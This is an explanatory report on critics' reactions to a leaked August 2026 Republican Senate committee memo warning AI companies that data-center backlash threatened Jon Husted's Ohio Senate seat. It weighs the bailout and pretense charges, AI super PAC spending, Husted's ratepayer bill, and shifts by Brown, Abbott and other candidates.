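# Critics' reactions to the leaked Republican Senate committee memo on data centers, August 2026

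## The memo and the Ohio Senate race

On August 18, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) sent artificial intelligence companies a private one-page memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk". The committee warned that public hostility to data centers could lose Republicans a US Senate seat in Ohio, and it told the companies that they would have to repair their image themselves. The news site Axios published the memo the next morning in *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026). Critics of the party and of the industry soon charged that Republicans were asking AI companies for a bailout, that the party's new toughness on data centers was a pretense, and that it wanted to change public opinion instead of policy.

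The NRSC is a party committee that raises and spends money to elect Republican senators, and it has no say in legislation. Its memo made news largely because the committee responsible for defending Ohio's Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, was telling the industry that attacks on him over data centers worked. His Democratic opponent, former senator Sherrod Brown, had been making those attacks since July. Cama (2026) pointed out in *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* that the race could also decide control of the Senate. The NRSC had described the race in a very different tone in an August 2025 memo. There the committee called Ohio a "Republican Stronghold", wrote that Brown faced "an even steeper climb" than in his losing 2024 campaign, and noted that Donald Trump had raised his share of the state's vote from 51.7 percent in 2016 to 55.2 percent in 2024.

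ABC News, in *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026), and the Ohio newsroom Signal Statewide, in *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026), each worked from their own copy of the memo. So did NPR, whose account MPR News (2026) carried. The memo's authenticity therefore does not depend on a single leak. The reports are vaguer about who received it. Isenstadt wrote of "top AI companies", and ABC News of AI companies operating in Ohio.

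An AI data center holds thousands of servers and needs a great deal of land and cooling water, and enough electricity to strain a local grid. It employs few people in the long run for its size, according to ABC News. By Isenstadt's count, the United States had more than 4,000 data centers online in August 2026, with over 3,000 more proposed or in progress. Neighbors object to the demand for power and water, the prospect of higher utility bills, the warehouse-like buildings and the small number of jobs. Some of the anger is about AI itself. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg told the New York Times that people's views depended largely on how near they lived to a data center, but that the buildings had also come to stand for the excesses of Silicon Valley (*The data center backlash bursts into the midterms*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

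Ohioans were divided over data centers. In the week of the memo, residents packed a public hearing in Millersport, near Columbus, to oppose a local project. Leaders of unions representing electrical workers, plumbers, carpenters and other building trades argued there that data centers meant good jobs. Signal Statewide reported that the locals groaned because the union leaders had driven in from Columbus and would not have to breathe the fumes of the gas-fired power plant planned for the site. According to Signal Statewide, Brown hesitated before taking up the issue because Democrats have long depended on those unions' support.

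Husted was Ohio's lieutenant governor when Gov. Mike DeWine, a fellow Republican, appointed him in January 2025 to the Senate seat that JD Vance had given up to become vice president. As the Washington Examiner explained in *Senate Republican super PAC to target Sherrod Brown during Ohio State-Texas game*, the November 2026 election was therefore a special election for the rest of Vance's term, and the winner would have to run again in 2028. Brown had held Ohio's other Senate seat from 2007 until he lost it to the Republican Bernie Moreno in 2024.

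### The text of the memo

Axios embedded the page from the document-hosting site DocumentCloud, and the news stories quote overlapping parts of it. Downs (2026), in *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?*, written for the conservative Daily Signal, quotes the opening and the advice to candidates. Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout* quotes the passage on advertising. Zhang (2026), in *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred*, on the left-wing site Truthout, quotes the longest version of the demand on the companies. Signal Statewide quotes the ending. Together, these quotations outline the memo's argument, though the order of the passages between the opening and the ending is an inference.

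The committee began by calling the race a "dead heat". ABC News reported that this claim rested on private polling, and the quoted passages include no percentages, sample sizes or question wording. Outsiders could only compare the claim with public polls, and two from Fox News had Brown eight points ahead. Different samples and turnout assumptions might explain the gap. The committee's motive might also explain it, since wanting companies to act quickly gave it some reason to describe the seat as endangered but still winnable.

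The committee blamed data centers, which it called "the new ingredient (and the new problem)". It said Brown had made his opposition to them the centerpiece of his campaign "because it works". As evidence, it cited three of his television ads, run at a cost of millions of dollars "to the tune of more than 6,000 points on television".

Campaigns buy and compare television time in points. One point is one exposure per 100 viewers in the target audience, so 6,000 points is about 60 exposures for the average viewer. If the three ads ran equally often, that viewer saw each of them about 20 times. According to Cama, Brown's first data center ad began airing in the week before July 14, roughly six weeks before the memo, which works out to about ten exposures a week. People who keep the television on all day would have seen the ads far more than 60 times, and those who watch only streaming services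 without political advertising might not have seen them at all. The calculation assumes that the figure describes a typical Ohio viewer. If it is instead a sum over the state's separate television markets, the number of exposures per person would be lower.

Much of this passage could be checked. In *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*, Parks (2026) reported on July 20 that Brown had released two more ads, which makes three with the first. A report by the Ohio television station WCPO, *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried*, also counted three. Isenstadt also put the spending in the millions.

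The committee also wrote that its polling showed the data center message to be "significantly more effective" than traditional ones, because it gave voters new information on an emerging topic. The explanation is plausible, since an attack that voters have not heard before has more room to move them than a familiar one about taxes or crime. But this claim is harder to test than the previous one, because the quoted text does not state how much more effective the message was or which messages it was compared with. By late August, candidates of both parties in the governor's races in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Florida were paying for their own data center ads, according to the New York Times article. The ads offer some indirect support for the claim, although they are good evidence of what strategists believed and weaker evidence of what moved voters.

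The committee went further in the memo's most quoted line, writing that data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Only the committee's unpublished polling could support ranking data centers above every other cause in a midterm year with an unpopular president. Outsiders could see that Brown had made data centers his main line of attack, but not how well Husted would have been doing without it.

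The committee wrote that neither campaigns nor party committees could repair "the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy". It said the companies that needed data centers had to change how Ohioans saw them by explaining "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". Until they did, it said, the issue would keep dominating the race.

The committee advised candidates by comparing two hypothetical opponents. The Republican would allow data centers only if residents approved them in a local vote and the centers paid for their own power, water and other utilities. The Democrat would stop all construction and so, in the committee's words, "cause America to lose the AI race to China". The committee wrote that Americans preferred the Republican "by overwhelming margins". That result would be unsurprising, because the description of the Republican combines two popular conditions,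 while the description of the Democrat includes a national defeat. Such a question can help a campaign choose its words, but it is a poor measure of how the public would divide over an actual policy.

The hypothetical Democrat also doesn't much resemble Brown. Brown's campaign told Downs that Ohioans should decide whether data centers are built in their own communities, which is close to the first half of the position the committee recommended to Republicans.

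Zhang also quotes the committee's view that Americans were "still making up their minds". This seems slightly at odds with another figure from the memo, reported in *Leaked GOP memo*, a summary on the aggregator Ground News, that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers. Both can be true if the opposition is widespread but weakly held, and the committee's plan seems to depend on that.

In the last part of the memo, the committee warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one". If the issue was still as potent in November, officials everywhere would treat Ohio as their reason to oppose the industry, and the campaign against data centers would "expand far beyond Ohio". The committee ended by saying that officials would learn "a cautionary lesson" from a defeat.

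Some of what the committee described as a future risk had already happened. On the day it sent the memo, Gov. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had courted data center investment for years, signed an order imposing strict conditions on developers. Axios reported in *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) that Gov. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, was pushing to restrict data centers in rural communities and end their tax incentives. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, had endorsed a one-year moratorium on construction. In Georgia, MPR News counted six ads that used data centers against Lt. Gov. Burt Jones, who lost the Republican runoff for governor in June. A defeat for Husted in Ohio might have hardened this trend, but it was already well under way.

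### Brown's ads and Husted's record

Brown's ads tied the data center industry to Husted. In one, the narrator calls him "the face of data centers in Ohio" and asks whom he is really working for. Downs traces the phrase to cleveland.com's reporting in March. In another, the narrator calls Husted a chief reason that Ohio has so many data centers and accuses him of having "force-fed" them to the state. According to MPR News, Brown's supporters accused Husted of giving corporations more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks and of making electric bills "spike by thousands of dollars".

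The central accusation has a solid basis. As lieutenant governor, Husted backed tax breaks for data centers and called the industry a tremendous economic opportunity for Ohioans, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). WCPO found that the ads were accurate in claiming he had helped bring many data centers to the state. DeWine, his former running mate, defended the policy, telling WCPO that data centers were valuable to Ohio's economic development and that people who complain about them often forget that they use them every day.

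Counts of Ohio's data centers vary. ABC News, citing the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for household utility customers, gives more than 200, the fifth most of any state. Downs also gives more than 200 but ranks Ohio sixth, and expects up to 80 more by 2030. In June, Axios put the total at nearly 200 in *Cuyahoga County's new data center playbook* (2026). In a Statehouse News Bureau interview that WYSU published in *Ohio's US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026), Brown said Husted had been the "point man" for 230 or 240 new data centers. That is more than most of the other counts for the entire state. Companies were still announcing large projects during the campaign. On August 17, the day before the memo, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a $1.5 billion investment in a data center in Pike County, in southern Ohio. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,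 will lease the center for 20 years.

The charge about tax breaks needs more qualification. Amazon, Meta and Google signed their agreements with Ohio between 2014 and 2018, under Gov. John Kasich, before Husted became lieutenant governor. Cleveland.com reported in *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026) that the agreements exempt any facility the companies build in the state from all sales tax for up to 40 years, if they meet certain investment targets. Husted later supported the policy and helped expand it, but he did not sign the most generous contracts.

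The ad's $2.5 billion figure is hard to check because the line, as MPR News quotes it, gives no time period. It might be a total over the life of long contracts. In March, *Data Centers, Ohio's Electric Grid, and Your Power Bill* (Goodnight, 2026), written for the progressive group Innovation Ohio, put the tax break at $140 million a year. At that rate, it would take nearly 18 years to reach $2.5 billion.

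The claim about electric bills looks exaggerated even on figures that favor Brown. Goodnight estimated that data centers would cost the average Ohio family $70 more a month by 2028. At $840 a year, a household would have to pay the increase for more than two years before it had lost $2,000, and in August 2026 the increase was still a forecast.

Brown himself had supported a data center project in the Columbus area in 2015, and Husted's campaign and the Senate Leadership Fund, a group that spends money to elect Republican senators, both used this against him. Downs notes that the tax break cost the state less at the time. The day before the memo, WYSU concluded that both men had changed their positions on an issue that had been uncontroversial for years. Husted's public statements shifted before Brown's ads began. In February he told reporters at the Statehouse that data centers should produce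 their own electricity and recycle their water, but he did not introduce a bill to make them pay for their power until July, after the ads had started.

In late May, DeWine had directed the chair of the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, the board that grants the exemptions, to stop considering new requests from data centers while a joint legislative committee studied their effects on energy use and rates, the environment and local communities. Townhall, in *Is Gov. DeWine Uncovering Data Center Realities* (2026), welcomed the step as a refreshing change from governors who compete to attract the industry. It was also a change for DeWine, who had earlier vetoed the legislature's attempt to abolish the tax break. During the pause, companies can still build in Ohio without an exemption, and those that already have one keep it, possibly into the 2050s for Amazon, Meta and Google.

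## The charge that Republicans were asking the AI industry for a bailout

The day the memo came out, Brown's campaign manager, Patrick Eisenhauer, told Downs that Husted was "begging his special-interest buddies and corporate friends" to bail out a failing campaign. Eisenhauer also accused Husted of bringing hundreds of data centers to Ohio and then blaming families for the higher utility rates that followed.

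Eisenhauer was wrong to attribute the begging to Husted. The NRSC wrote the memo, and Eisenhauer offered no evidence that Husted was involved in it. But the committee was plainly acting on Husted's behalf, and the distinction probably meant little to voters.

Other Ohio Democrats repeated their existing criticisms of Husted. Tony Wen, the state party's spokesman, told ABC News that Ohioans would hold Husted accountable for their higher utility bills. Brown told WCPO that Husted was "the front guy on all these data centers" and could have put guardrails in place while helping to run the state.

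WCPO also reported that Democrats were already using the leaked memo to raise money. Such appeals work best when donors expect corporate money to reach the other side soon, so Democrats had their own reason to treat the memo as a request for cash. Brown also had some reason to expect corporate spending against him. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, helped unseat him in 2024 (super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that the founders of Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, hoped to repeat Fairshake's success, and that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was backing both super PACs.

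### Other readers who saw a request for money

Several journalists read the memo much as Eisenhauer did. Signal Statewide wrote that the committee seemed to be calling on the tech industry to start putting up money. The New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer described the memo as "a desperate plea" for the industry to finance an advertising campaign. Gizmodo went further, arguing that Republicans wanted the companies to spend heavily on their own image and on Republican candidates, though it acknowledged that the memo only implied the request for spending on candidates.

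Gizmodo relied partly on Katie Harbath, who once worked at the NRSC. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she later worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade and founded the consulting firm Anchor Change. In a Substack post that Gizmodo quoted, Harbath called the memo "a bat signal to outside groups" and wrote that she had never seen anything like it.

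Federal law forbids super PACs from coordinating their advertising with candidates or parties. Campaigns get around this by publishing their polling and strategy where friendly groups will find them. The memo contained information such a group would want, including how much television advertising Brown had bought and which attacks were working. Harbath has worked inside the committee, which makes her reading somewhat more credible.

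A bat signal has to be public, but the committee sent its memo privately. The comparison therefore fits only if someone on the Republican side wanted the memo to leak, or if the committee expected the companies to pass the information on to the groups they fund.

Harbath's main evidence was a remark an unnamed Republican operative made to Axios. The operative complained that Republican groups had spent months raising money from tech companies while holding back resources that could have helped candidates under attack. "Maybe they should stop trying to shake down these tech companies," the operative said of the NRSC, suggesting that it start spending what it had already raised.

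Harbath called this the clearest sign that the memo was a signal to outside groups. The operative's complaint shows that at least one party insider thought the committee was pressing companies for money. But the complaint was mainly about money that the groups had not spent, and the operative did not explain why the committee had written the memo. Axios did not name the operative, so readers cannot tell whether the person worked for a tech company or a rival Republican group.

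Lisa Desjardins of PBS read the memo differently. She said the committee meant that its candidates were not to blame and that Big Tech had to change its messaging. On this reading, the committee was also preparing an excuse in case Husted lost.

### What the committee asked the companies to do

In the published passages, the committee asked the companies only to change how Ohioans saw data centers. It did not ask for a donation, mention a sum or name a group that should receive money.

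There is good evidence that Republicans meant this literally. About three weeks before the memo, Husted made much the same complaint in public, telling an interviewer that data center companies had done "a terrible job of talking about the value and virtue of it", WYSU reported. He said they had "earned that backlash" by not being open about the benefits and not offering things like paying local energy bills. A company could meet that complaint by paying the bills, without spending anything on an election. And a committee that wants donations can ask for them directly, as the NRSC routinely does.

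The case for reading the memo as a request for money rests mostly on its timing. The committee was writing eleven weeks before the election and wanted voters' perceptions fixed "quickly". It measured the problem in television advertising, noting that Brown's ads amounted to "more than a month's worth of messaging" at a critical time. Companies could not change opinion across a state of nearly 12 million people in that time through public hearings. They would have had to buy a lot of advertising. According to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026), Republicans wanted the companies to do whatever it took to stem the backlash, and tech giants were already scrambling to put together media campaigns.

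The New York Times's reading therefore seems the most accurate. The committee never mentioned advertising by the companies, but it is hard to see how else they could have done what it wanted in the time available. Gizmodo's further claim that the companies were supposed to pay for Republican campaigns has much less support in the memo.

An industry ad about jobs and electricity bills could have helped Husted without naming him, because it would have weakened Brown's main attack. In that sense, "bail out" was a fair description of what the committee hoped for, though "begging" for campaign money was not.

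### How much AI money was available

The AI industry could have afforded a bailout. A tracker of political contributions in Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, lists more than $207 million from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients during the 2026 election cycle. Of this, Leading the Future received $75.1 million and Donald Trump received $42 million.

Published fundraising totals vary widely. Signal Statewide also put Leading the Future's total at $75 million, while Gizmodo gave at least $140 million. In July, CNBC reported that the two biggest AI political networks had together raised more than $200 million, a figure it took from the groups themselves. The office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, republished CNBC's analysis as *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The higher totals may include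 money that donors had promised but not yet paid, or money given to affiliated nonprofits.

The two networks also want different policies. Leading the Future favors light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Gizmodo counted Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to Public First's nonprofit arm among the money flowing into politics. But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic had given the nonprofit millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

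The NRSC received about $1.1 million from the AI sources that Citation Needed tracks, roughly half of one percent of the total. SLF PAC, which supports Senate Republicans, received $1.75 million. Their Democratic counterparts, the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee and the super PAC SMP, received about $700,000 and $2.05 million. Each party's two groups therefore received roughly $2.8 million, but another $965,000 went to One Team Senate Majority, which also supports Senate Republicans. In June 2026, one activist complained to The Philadelphia Inquirer that "the big corporations that have money are donating to both sides."

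These figures give the operative's "shake down" complaint only limited support. The NRSC did take money from the AI industry, but Brown had spent millions of dollars on three ads, and the committee's $1.1 million would have done little to counter them. The complaint looks somewhat stronger when other technology businesses, including cryptocurrency firms, are counted. By late August, Citation Needed had traced $3.1 million from all of these industries to a related committee called NRSC Victory, though this was still a small sum for a party defending Senate seats in several states.

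Leading the Future had much more to spend. It held $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $10 million to each of two affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). One of them, American Mission, backs Republicans. If the committee was hoping for help from a super PAC, Leading the Future was the obvious candidate.

Until then, however, the AI super PACs had spent mostly on primaries and on influencing how AI would be regulated. Sledge calculated from federal records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. There they fought over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law. Data centers were a separate issue, and others were paying for most of the ads about them. An NPR analysis in MPR News'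 *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on ads that mentioned data centers.

The AI super PACs didn't rush to help after the memo either. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The most spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, so any help these groups gave Husted was smaller.

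According to Sledge, the super PACs were cautious because they had realized how unpopular AI had become. Caution would have made particular sense in Ohio, where Brown was already asking voters whom Husted really worked for. Brown could have pointed to an ad for Husted funded by AI investors as the answer. But the totals exclude what companies spent promoting data centers in general, because companies do not have to report an ad as election spending if it names no candidate.

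### Husted's reply and his bill

Husted's campaign did not deny that Republicans had asked the industry for help. His spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, told Downs that he had introduced legislation "requiring data center companies to pay for the power they use" and to return excess electricity to the grid. She said data centers should remain "a local decision". She also accused Brown of doing nothing about the issue during three decades in Congress and pretending to care now because it was an election year.

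Natoce overstated the bill, which Sen. Jon Husted introduced on July 20. Husted's staff described it more carefully in the press release *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026), writing that it would require states to "consider" new standards. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) matches that description and contains nothing about returning electricity to the grid.

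The bill would add a standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which lists practices that state regulators must consider but may reject. Under the new standard, a utility that has to upgrade power plants, transmission lines or local wires to serve a large data center would have to set its rates so that the data center paid the full extra cost, even if it later closed or bought its power elsewhere. The utility would also have to obtain money or a financial guarantee from the data center before starting the work. This is meant to prevent a utility from building a power plant for a data center that never opens and then charging its other customers for it.

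State regulators would have one year to begin considering the standard and two years to adopt or reject it. They could skip the process if they had already held a proceeding on a comparable standard, or if their legislature had voted on one, whatever the result.

The standard would apply only to data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site, roughly what 80,000 American homes use on average. It would also cover only customers that sought or signed a power contract after the bill became law. Ohio's existing data centers could therefore keep paying under their current contracts, and households whose bills had already risen because of them would get no relief.

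Natoce said the bill would guarantee that data centers pay for their power, but it cannot do that because it leaves the decision to the states. Husted could reasonably reply that he never wanted Washington to impose the rules. He had told WYSU that the federal government had little business regulating data centers and that local governments and residents should make the choices, and the bill is consistent with that view. It also had some Democratic support, since Rep. Kathy Castor of Florida introduced the House version with Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican.

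The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Husted will not be in the Senate to reintroduce it, because Brown defeated him on November 3 (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026, *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election*).

Husted was less clear about subsidies. In the July interview he said Ohio should stop awarding new data centers its large sales tax break, which he had once fiercely supported. In September, Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, warned that the federal government would tax away such subsidies if companies and states did not give them up. Husted's office would not say whether he agreed, according to News From The States' *Ohio US Senator calls to end data center subsidies* (2026). He may have objected only to the federal tax, which would fit his view that Washington should stay out of the matter.

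### Brown's own record on data centers

Republicans had begun accusing Brown of hypocrisy before the memo leaked. On August 12, the Republican National Committee published Lovell (2026), *Sherrod Brown's Data Center Flip-Flop Exposes Stunning Hypocrisy*, which reproduced parts of a Fox News report from four days earlier. Fox News had found a 2015 press release in which Brown called the construction of a third data center in central Ohio "great news for New Albany and central Ohio" and praised Amazon's growth in the region. WYSU also cited an archived release in which Brown celebrated Amazon's investments, so the accusation does not depend on a partisan source.

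Husted used almost the same words a few years later. One month after he became lieutenant governor, Google announced a $600 million data center in New Albany, and he called it "great news for our state", according to BG Independent Media's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*. Few people objected to such large investments when the two men welcomed them.

But they had different powers. Husted had just taken office in the state government that gave Google's project a reported $43.5 million sales tax break. Brown was a US senator in 2015 and had no vote on Ohio's tax breaks, although the company he praised that year had received $81 million in state incentives in 2014 for another data center. The press release shows that Brown changed his mind, but not that he shared Husted's responsibility for bringing the industry to Ohio.

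By 2026 Brown wanted the state to end the tax breaks. Signal Akron reported that he told Spectrum News he saw no reason to spend public money on attracting data centers. His new position was popular, but it put him at odds with the construction unions. That makes it harder to dismiss his change of mind as mere opportunism, though he did wait until an election year to campaign on it.

Brown has also taken money from the industry, though too little to pay for much television advertising. ProPublica lists eight contributions from Google's political action committee to his campaign committee, Friends of Sherrod Brown, between March 2012 and August 2024, totaling $20,000. The most recent, for $5,000, came during the campaign he lost to Moreno. The AI investor Marc Andreessen gave a similarly small sum directly to Husted's campaign, $3,500 in November 2025, according to Citation Needed.

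## The charge that Republicans were pulling the wool over the public's eyes

Brown's campaign attacked Republicans for turning to AI companies for help, while other critics attacked what the party was telling voters. On August 20, the progressive news site Common Dreams published *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'*, an article about Republicans who had started calling for limits on data centers. The headline quotes Charlie Blaettler, political director of the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against the AI industry's influence in politics.

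Blaettler said Republicans were panicking because they had "sold out to the AI industry" long ago and were now realizing how unpopular its agenda was. According to Blaettler, the party and "AI's unaccountable billionaires" were looking for "a new way to pull the wool over the eyes of the public" and wanted "a Congress that will do their bidding".

Blaettler's statement, as quoted by Common Dreams, mentions neither the memo nor data centers. Blaettler made it on August 19, the day Axios published the memo, and may well have had the memo in mind. But that same afternoon Weigel (2026), in *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers*, reported for the news site Semafor that Republicans who had cheered the AI boom were recasting themselves as "middle-ground pragmatists". Common Dreams took most of its examples from Weigel and used the memo once, quoting the committee's line that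 data centers had become "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" to show that the party had noticed the backlash.

Common Dreams also called the memo internal, although the committee had sent it to AI companies. The mistake weakened the outlet's case, because a private message from the party to the industry is better evidence for Blaettler's account of the two working together than a message among party staff would be.

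### Who runs and funds the Guardrails Alliance

The Guardrails Alliance, which Common Dreams described as a coalition, is also a super PAC. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it on June 18 with money from tech employees, labor unions and parents. According to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026), it had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections.

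The Alliance's federal filing shows that it had received much less than $5 million by June 30. The total was $741,777.63, as Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, for the business magazine Inc. The $5 million may have included pledges. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that two OpenAI employees gave $205,000. That is more than a quarter of the receipts, and nearly all of it came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, also lists two unions among the funders, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.

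The Alliance therefore had a partisan reason to tell voters that Republicans could not be trusted on AI. Gage writes that such groups want to make AI money toxic and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the Alliance would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, but the third was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whose opponent was a democratic socialist. Gage also lists Husted among the Alliance's general election targets.

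Blaettler's language was standard for the group. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* objects to "a handful of unaccountable billionaires" controlling the most powerful technology ever built and promises to name politicians who take the industry's money.

### The argument behind the statement

Blaettler argues, roughly, that Republicans supported the AI industry and took its money, then began to talk about guardrails when they saw that voters had turned against it. In this debate, "guardrails" usually means conditions on building data centers. In Blaettler's view, Republicans changed their message to win seats in a Congress that would go on serving the industry.

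Few people would dispute that Republicans backed the industry, and the NRSC plainly acknowledges the backlash in its memo. The claim about money is true but incomplete, because the industry's spending supported Democrats too. By July, according to Citation Needed, the Leading the Future network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. It had also spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, but practically all of that $8 million went toward defeating one candidate, Alex Bores, in New York.

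It is harder to establish whether Republicans meant what they said about guardrails. Some candidates had recently praised data centers on the record, so their earlier statements can be compared with their new positions. Another question is whether those positions would have cost the industry anything.

### Abbott's restrictions in Texas

Greg Abbott, who was seeking a fourth term as governor of Texas, changed his position considerably, and as governor he had the power to act. In November 2025 he joined Google's chief executive to announce a $40 billion investment and said that "Texas is the epicenter of AI development" (Office of the Texas Governor, press release, *Governor Abbott, Google Announce $40 Billion Investment In Texas*, 2025). Nine months later he told ABC News that data center companies had "dug their own grave" by moving into communities without first winning support.

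In June, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to charge data centers for all the electrical infrastructure built to serve them, and he called for phasing out their tax incentives, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026). In early August, he ordered the state's utility commission and the operator of its main power grid to stop approving new data center connections until they had audited the pending projects.

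In *Greg Abbott turned from data center 'epicenter' booster to skeptic*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that the August order stalled about 1,800 projects. Their developers had asked for about 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. These numbers overstate the order's harm to the industry, because many of the requests were for projects that nobody would ever build. A count of Texas projects further along in planning came to about 100 gigawatts.

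Even so, the governor's office said three developers, including CoreWeave, had agreed to comply with the new standards in Abbott's order, and at least one had abandoned its plans instead. Even if Abbott was only pretending to restrain data centers, the order put him at odds with Trump, who called his approach a mistake and said the industry "could be bigger than oil".

But the order was temporary, and its enforcement was disputed. The consumer group Public Citizen said the state's environmental agency had kept issuing permits to data centers after Abbott ordered a pause, according to The Texas Tribune. The agency said it was complying.

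Some of Abbott's other statements committed him to very little. At an event in Bullard, East Texas, he said the state "must prohibit" companies from building AI data centers in rural neighborhoods. His campaign then said he wanted legislators to establish "best practices", such as setbacks and noise-reducing equipment, rather than a prohibition. The campaign of his Democratic opponent, state Rep. Gina Hinojosa, collected press reports on these reversals in *Top Abbott Donors Cash In On The Data Center Boom* (2026).

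Abbott could not repeal the tax breaks alone, and the legislature was not due to meet until January 2027. Hinojosa told Weigel that Abbott would call a special session if he were serious, and predicted that he would change his position "the day after the election". A Texas governor can call a special session whenever he wants, and Abbott had been asking for the repeal since June. By putting it off until 2027, he could campaign on it without having to show that he could pass it. The legislators who would vote on it were also getting money from the industry. In April, Lee (2026), in *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers*, reported that data center developers had already donated millions of dollars to influence Texas elections.

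The Houston Chronicle, which Hinojosa's campaign quoted at length, found that Abbott had taken $1 million in April from Ed Roski Jr., whose real estate company leases Texas warehouses to Google. He also took $500,000 in June from Kelcy Warren, whose pipeline company supplies natural gas to data centers. Elon Musk and the head of an energy company that builds data centers gave $500,000 each. Including two smaller donors, the Chronicle's examples total about $2.9 million.

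In an ad that began running the week of the memo, Hinojosa said Abbott had received $20 million from data center executives and companies. That figure presumably covers more years or many more donors. It also depends on whether people in businesses like pipelines and warehouses, which were profitable long before the AI boom, count as data center donors.

The donations do not show that Abbott's restrictions were fake, and donors who hoped to prevent them failed. But some donors may not have minded the restrictions. Warren's company, for example, sells gas, and a data center that cannot get a grid connection may build its own gas-fired power plant.

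### Tiffany, Ramaswamy, Rogers and Barrett

None of the other candidates held an office with the power to restrict data centers in their states, so voters could judge them only by their promises and records.

By August, Tom Tiffany, a Wisconsin congressman and the Republican nominee for governor, wanted to repeal tax incentives for data centers and was calling his Democratic opponent, Milwaukee County Executive David Crowley, "Data Center David". A few months earlier, Tiffany had called data centers "exciting new technology", according to the New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Common Dreams wrote that his new stance conflicted with his House votes and fundraising, but it did not name a vote or a donor.

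Tiffany's nickname for Crowley came from a 2025 clip in which Crowley supported making Wisconsin an "AI and data hub". Weigel considered the policy differences between the two men minor. Both wanted communities to have a say and data centers to pay for their electricity, and neither wanted a moratorium, though Crowley also wanted the centers to run entirely on renewable power. Tiffany was attacking Crowley as a friend of data centers while agreeing with him on most of the policy. The attack worked even on some progressives who had preferred Crowley's primary rival, the democratic socialist Francesca Hong. They shared Tiffany's clips and condemned Crowley. Of all the cases, this one best fits Blaettler's description, though people were misled by the attack on Crowley rather than by Tiffany's own proposals.

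Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, said in 2025 that he wanted friendlier rules for anyone building "an AI data center or Bitcoin mining firm or whatever". After he won the primary in May, he promised an executive order to halt new construction unless communities received tax breaks and environmental protections. As stated, this was tougher than anything Tiffany proposed, but its effect would have depended on the conditions, since a developer could meet weak ones by offering a town a modest payment. The timing suggests calculation, because Ramaswamy changed his emphasis once he needed votes from outside his party.

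Mike Rogers endorsed a one-year statewide data center moratorium in his Senate campaign in Michigan, according to Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026). A US senator cannot impose one, so Rogers was promising to support a measure that others would have to enact. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NPR that the federal government "doesn't really play a role" in permitting new data centers, MPR News reported.

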